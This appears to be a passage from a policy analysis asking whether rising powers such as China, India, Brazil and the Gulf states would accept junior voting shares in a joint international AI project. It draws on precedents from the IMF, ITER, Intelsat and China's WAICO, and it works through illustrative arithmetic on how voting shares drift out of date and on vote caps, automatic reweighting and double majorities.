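Staying in an institution is easier than joining one. Brazil, China, India and Russia never had to decide at the height of their growth whether to join the Fund with a small share. The first three were original members, long before anyone called them rising powers, and Russia joined in 1992, when it badly needed money.

ITER and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank are closer precedents than the IMF, because rising powers joined each one knowing that another member would have far more votes. In return, China and India got a veto over ITER's budget, and India became the bank's largest borrower.

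Brazil, India and Russia certainly benefited from membership of the Fund, as all three borrowed from it in the 1990s. Membership also placed little burden on them, so a government could think its share unfair, expect no improvement and still see no reason to leave.

The hope of a larger share seems to have mattered less in keeping rising powers in the Fund. None of them left during the five years they waited for the US Congress to approve the 2010 realignment, and in 2012 they pledged another $75 billion. Those years are an imperfect test, because they could still expect Congress to approve it eventually, as it did. But members have agreed on no realignment since 2010 and have set no date for the next one, and still no country has left because of its share of the votes.

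Rising powers have stayed in the IMF despite unfair voting shares mostly because membership costs little and no other lender is comparable. An AI body that was cheap to join and left its members free to pursue their own research could probably keep them on similar terms. A project that cost billions and restricted that research would have to offer them much better terms.

### What an AI project would offer and demand

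| | IMF | Joint AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to a junior member | Loans in a crisis, new SDRs | Access to models, research and perhaps profits |
| Security stakes | Mostly indirect | Direct, because armed forces could use the same models |
| Leaving | The member gets its quota back | The project has spent the money |
| The leader's power outside the votes | Influence over management and staff | Control of chips, data centres and export rules |
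| Time for shares to go out of date | Decades | Perhaps a few years |

An AI body could offer its members larger benefits than the IMF does. Most IMF members need a loan only occasionally, but every member of an AI body could use advanced AI every day. Once a model exists, serving another country takes only the computing power to run it, so a leading country could share access generously even if it kept most of the votes.

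Countries can already get some of this without joining anything. Chinese companies release models that anyone can download, and Indian start-ups use them to save money. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an India's World magazine explainer prepared with AI assistance, cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In the last week of June 2026, its customers used Chinese models for 25 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process), 78 percent more than the roughly 14 trillion for American models. These figures show that Chinese models are popular where buyers can easily compare prices, but not which country's models the world uses more, because OpenRouter is only one marketplace and many customers buy directly from American companies.

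A country can also keep using a model it has downloaded even if the maker or the maker's government changes its mind about sharing it, so it does not need a vote to protect its access. But it relies on companies to keep releasing new models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), doubts that they can. They can charge little for models that anyone may copy, and may lack the money to keep competing. If she is right, free models could fall behind, and a junior share in a leading project would become more attractive.

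The security stakes make the Fund a much less encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union sent delegates to Bretton Woods and could have had the third-largest quota, $1,200 million, but it never joined. Historians give several reasons, including its reluctance to disclose economic data. The Fund was asking it only for money and statistics, whereas joining an AI project would require a strategic rival to let inspectors check its data centres and to rely on a system largely under American control.

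Junior members would also have to trust the leading country not to cut off their access to its AI models. The United States cannot block an IMF loan alone, but it can restrict access to American AI models by regulation, whatever an international board has decided. In June 2026, according to India's World, the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the limits after additional safeguards were in place. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warned that a country dependent on either American or Chinese technology could lose access overnight.

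The episode gives governments a recent reason to worry that the United States might cut off partners in a joint project, but it does not prove this, because it was short and had a stated safety purpose. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks rapid changes in American policy may make China look like the steadier partner.

### How fast shares would go out of date

Suppose an AI project has two members. In the first year, the leader contributes 80 units of computing power and the junior member contributes 20, so they have 80 and 20 percent of the votes. The leader's contribution then grows by 20 percent a year and the junior member's by 60 percent, but nobody revises the votes.

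| Years after founding | Leader's contribution | Junior member's contribution | Junior member's share of contributions | Junior member's voting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 96 | 32 | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 115 | 51 | 31% | 20% |
| 3 | 138 | 82 | 37% | 20% |
| 4 | 166 | 131 | 44% | 20% |
| 5 | 199 | 210 | 51% | 20% |

After five years, the junior member contributes more than the leader but still has a fifth of the votes. Five years is also the normal interval between the IMF's general quota reviews, and roughly how long the US Congress took to approve the 2010 reform.

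The same delay does much less damage when contributions follow the growth of economies. If the leader grew by 3 percent a year and the junior member by 8 percent, the junior member's share of contributions would rise from 20 to only 24 percent in five years. The two members' shares would be equal after about 29 years, compared with a little under five in the AI example. Revising shares as slowly as the Fund does could be tolerable at these growth rates, but could quickly become absurd at those in the AI example.

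The growth rates are invented, and the leader could just as well grow faster. If the leader grew by 60 percent a year and the junior member by 20, the junior member would provide less than 6 percent of contributions after five years. Fixed votes would protect it by keeping its share of the votes at 20 percent. A government should want shares that adjust if it is sure it will catch up, but may prefer fixed shares if it fears falling further behind.

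Fast growth also makes it harder to leave an AI project. At 60 percent growth a year, a national programme roughly quadruples in three years. A country that stopped its own programme to join the project, and left after three years, would restart at about a quarter of the size it could have reached, and would have lost some of its researchers' experience. The IMF returns a departing member's money, but an AI project could not make up for the lost time.

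### What China built instead

China started its own AI organization rather than wait for an invitation to an American-led project. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European standards project in China, lists eight more that joined soon afterwards, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. According to Xinhua, the foreign ministry announced on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify the agreement and that WAICO had 38 founding members.

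The organisation went from proposal to signed treaty in less than a year, whereas the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank took about 20 months. That speed is what we would expect if the opposing argument were right. China also had an advantage in AI that it lacked in crisis lending. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would make little headway without its impressive models, and notes that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released one of these models, Kimi K3, just before the conference opened.

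But nobody had offered China a junior share for it to turn down. WAICO is also a different kind of body from a joint development project. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a regional communications body, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. China could run WAICO and still join a development project if the terms were good enough.

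Members of WAICO give up very little. According to Xinhua's report of 19 July, joining does not affect a country's cooperation with others or place unnecessary limits on its AI development. In return, members can expect training and technical help. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that China promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If all of these went to the 37 members other than China, each would get about 27 places a year. The benefit is modest, but so is the commitment, so WAICO's popularity is weak evidence that the same countries would accept a junior share in an expensive institution.

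WAICO's voting rule would be better evidence. Its founding agreement creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat (Magliveras 2026), and SESEC describes the Council as the body that takes decisions. Xinhua reported in July that the agreement covers decision procedures, but it did not explain how the Council votes or how members divide the costs. Neither did SESEC or the foreign ministry's account of the signing. Blablová wrote in August that little was known about the organisation's funding.

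The organisation's commitment to sovereign equality does not show that its members have equal votes. The United Nations is also based on sovereign equality, but five of its members have a veto in the Security Council.

If WAICO does give its members equal votes, China will have claimed less formal power there than in its infrastructure bank, where it has a veto. It may not need more, because the organisation has no large loans to approve and China supplies the models and training that attract many of the members. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, another of the experts in CEIAS's collection, expects institutions like this to spread Chinese approaches by training officials and setting technical standards, which other members can then promote elsewhere.

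Equal votes also suit China in larger forums. China and Zambia lead a group of eighty countries and UN entities on building AI skills and capacity, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and China calls the UN the "main channel" for global AI governance. A country with many supporters among developing states can gain more from equal votes than from contribution-weighted votes, at least while it contributes less than the largest contributor.

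### Which countries might say yes

Rising powers have different alternatives, so the same offer could attract one and insult another.

| | What it could do without the project | In WAICO? | Likely attitude to a junior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Build advanced models itself | Founder | Would refuse without a veto on the main questions |
| India | Use American and Chinese models and slowly build its own | No | Might accept with guaranteed access |
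| Brazil | Use others' models | Yes | Would probably accept if the cost were low |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Buy chips and build data centres, with American permission | Not among the 37 on SESEC's list | Would probably accept in return for chips |
| US allies | Depend on American models, but supply parts the United States needs | No, for the main ones | Would probably accept with guaranteed access |

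China has the strongest alternative to joining and the least reason to accept a junior share. Votes based on computing power, or on MacAskill's plan, would leave it far behind the United States. China tolerates trailing the United States at the IMF, where it risks little by doing so. A veto like the one it has at ITER might persuade it to join, but an American-led project in a hurry would find it hard to offer one.

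The terms could change with China's progress in AI. If China fell well behind, it would have more reason to join, but the United States would have less reason to offer it much. If China caught up, the United States might offer more, but China would no longer need to join. There may be only a short period in which both countries would accept the same share for China.

India is the most informative case because it has turned down WAICO. It sent officials to the Shanghai conference but did not sign, and was the only founding member of BRICS to stay out. India's World attributes this to concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to poor relations between the two countries. Yet India joined China's infrastructure bank, where China has a veto. It seems willing to let China lead a bank that lends it money but not an organisation that could influence its technology, and equal votes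 would not necessarily change that.

A small share in an American-led project would raise a similar worry about dependence, though India has no border dispute with the United States. India could not easily develop AI on its own. Its government allocated 20 billion rupees to AI for the financial year ending in March 2026 and spent 3.79 billion, less than a fifth. India might therefore accept few votes if the founding treaty protected its access to the models and helped it develop some of its own.

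Brazil pressed hard for votes at the IMF, but it would give up less than China by joining an AI project because it has no comparable programme to stop. Under WAICO's own rules, Brazil's membership need not prevent it from also joining an American-led body, though the United States might be less accommodating. India's World describes an American policy of supplying AI to trusted partners, with access depending partly on political alignment.

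The Gulf states could contribute money and electricity, which an AI project would need in large amounts. Oman signed the WAICO agreement, but Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not on SESEC's list. Both depend on American chips. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* appeared alongside a headline about the United States relaxing chip restrictions on the UAE after its support in the conflict with Iran. That is thin evidence of what either government would sign, but chips may matter more to them than votes. Saudi Arabia has also used a large loan to win a larger share before, at the IMF in 1981.

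**US allies** such as Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom are mostly not rising powers in AI, and they have good reason to accept a junior share. They rely on the United States for defence, and they accepted an American majority in Intelsat when the United States had a large lead in satellites. But the June 2026 restriction applied to foreign nationals, presumably including theirs, so they too would want more than a promise of continued access.

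A junior share is therefore most likely to attract countries that could not build the most advanced systems anyway. They would bring useful money, chips and electricity. But their agreement would do little to prevent a race between the United States and China, and preventing that race is a large part of the case for a joint project. The technology news site TNW reported in *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* that the two governments were preparing their first official AI talks under President Trump. They may find it easier to agree on a few limits that bind both than on shares in a common project.

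### Could better rules help?

The founders could write **automatic reweighting** into the treaty, so that votes followed contributions without a new negotiation. The result would depend on which years' contributions counted. In the example above, the junior member provides 51 percent of contributions in the fifth year. It would have 44 percent of the votes if they followed the previous year's contributions, and 39 percent if they followed an average of the previous three years. The IMF's formula averages GDP over three years, which does little harm when economies grow slowly but would leave a fast-growing AI power with a much smaller share of votes than of current contributions.

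The leader could do the same calculation before signing. A rule that gave the junior member a majority within six years might bring about the outcome the leader wanted to prevent by joining. Automatic reweighting could also encourage members to race to build data centres, since more chips would earn more votes.

**Changes that need no new legislative consent** would avoid another five-year wait. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has a commission that fights foot-and-mouth disease in Europe. Under the procedure in *Amendments to the Constitution*, a resolution on that commission, changes that create no new obligations for members take effect once the FAO's council agrees.

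A larger share normally comes with a larger payment, which is a new obligation. The treaty could let votes change automatically while legislatures kept control of the money, but a legislature that disliked its country's smaller voting share could then refuse the next payment. The US Congress delayed the IMF's 2010 reform even though the reform would not have increased the country's total commitment to the Fund.

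Such a rule also needs to be in the treaty from the start. At the Common Fund for Commodities, which supports producers of raw materials, every member must accept any change to the procedure for amending the fund's agreement. Its governing council combined such a change with other amendments in a single decision, so every member had to accept the whole package. IMF members created a similar problem in 2010 when they tied new quotas to an amendment about the Executive Board.

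A cap on voting shares would keep the largest contributor from deciding everything alone, as Intelsat's 40 percent cap eventually did. Suppose four members contribute 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent, and decisions require a simple majority. If the treaty caps any member's votes at 40 percent and divides the excess among the others in proportion to their contributions, the four would hold 40, 30, 15 and 15 percent of the votes. The largest contributor would then need the support of at least one other member.

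| | Contribution | Banzhaf index without a cap | Votes with a cap | Banzhaf index with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 60% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Member B | 20% | 0 | 30% | 16.7% |
| Members C and D, each | 10% | 0 | 15% | 16.7% |

The cap takes away half of A's power, but B gets no more of it than C or D, although B contributes twice as much as either. If B is the rising power, it may feel that its contribution supports the smaller members' influence. A may also object to providing 60 percent of the resources but getting only 40 percent of the votes, and could reduce its contribution. The cap would eventually limit B too if B kept growing.

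**Double majorities**, which count members as well as weighted votes, protect a country only if enough other members agree with it. If China joined the United States and eight of its partners as the tenth founder of MacAskill's project, a two-thirds rule would require seven founders to agree, and the other nine could reach that number without China.

China could solve this by bringing its own supporters. If all 38 members of WAICO joined with equal status, they would outnumber the original nine founders by more than four to one and could block any decision. The United States would be unlikely to accept that. The two sides could agree on a double majority much more easily if neither could predict how the members would divide, but many of the divisions on AI are already visible.

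Expiry dates on voting shares would force members to reconsider them after, say, three years. The IMF's missed and extended deadlines are a discouraging precedent, because members content with the existing shares lost nothing from the delay. A stricter treaty could specify that votes automatically follow current contributions if members fail to agree in time, so that countries with more votes than their contributions justify would no longer benefit from delay.

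That would work only while the leader still needed the treaty. If the leader had most of the data centres and a finished system, it might prefer to let the agreement lapse. Members could instead put expiry dates on their contributions, as the BRIC countries did with their loans to the IMF. A country might lease chips to the project for two years at a time and renew only if its votes had kept pace. It would get its chips back when the lease ended, but whoever held the model weights would keep the model those chips had helped to train.
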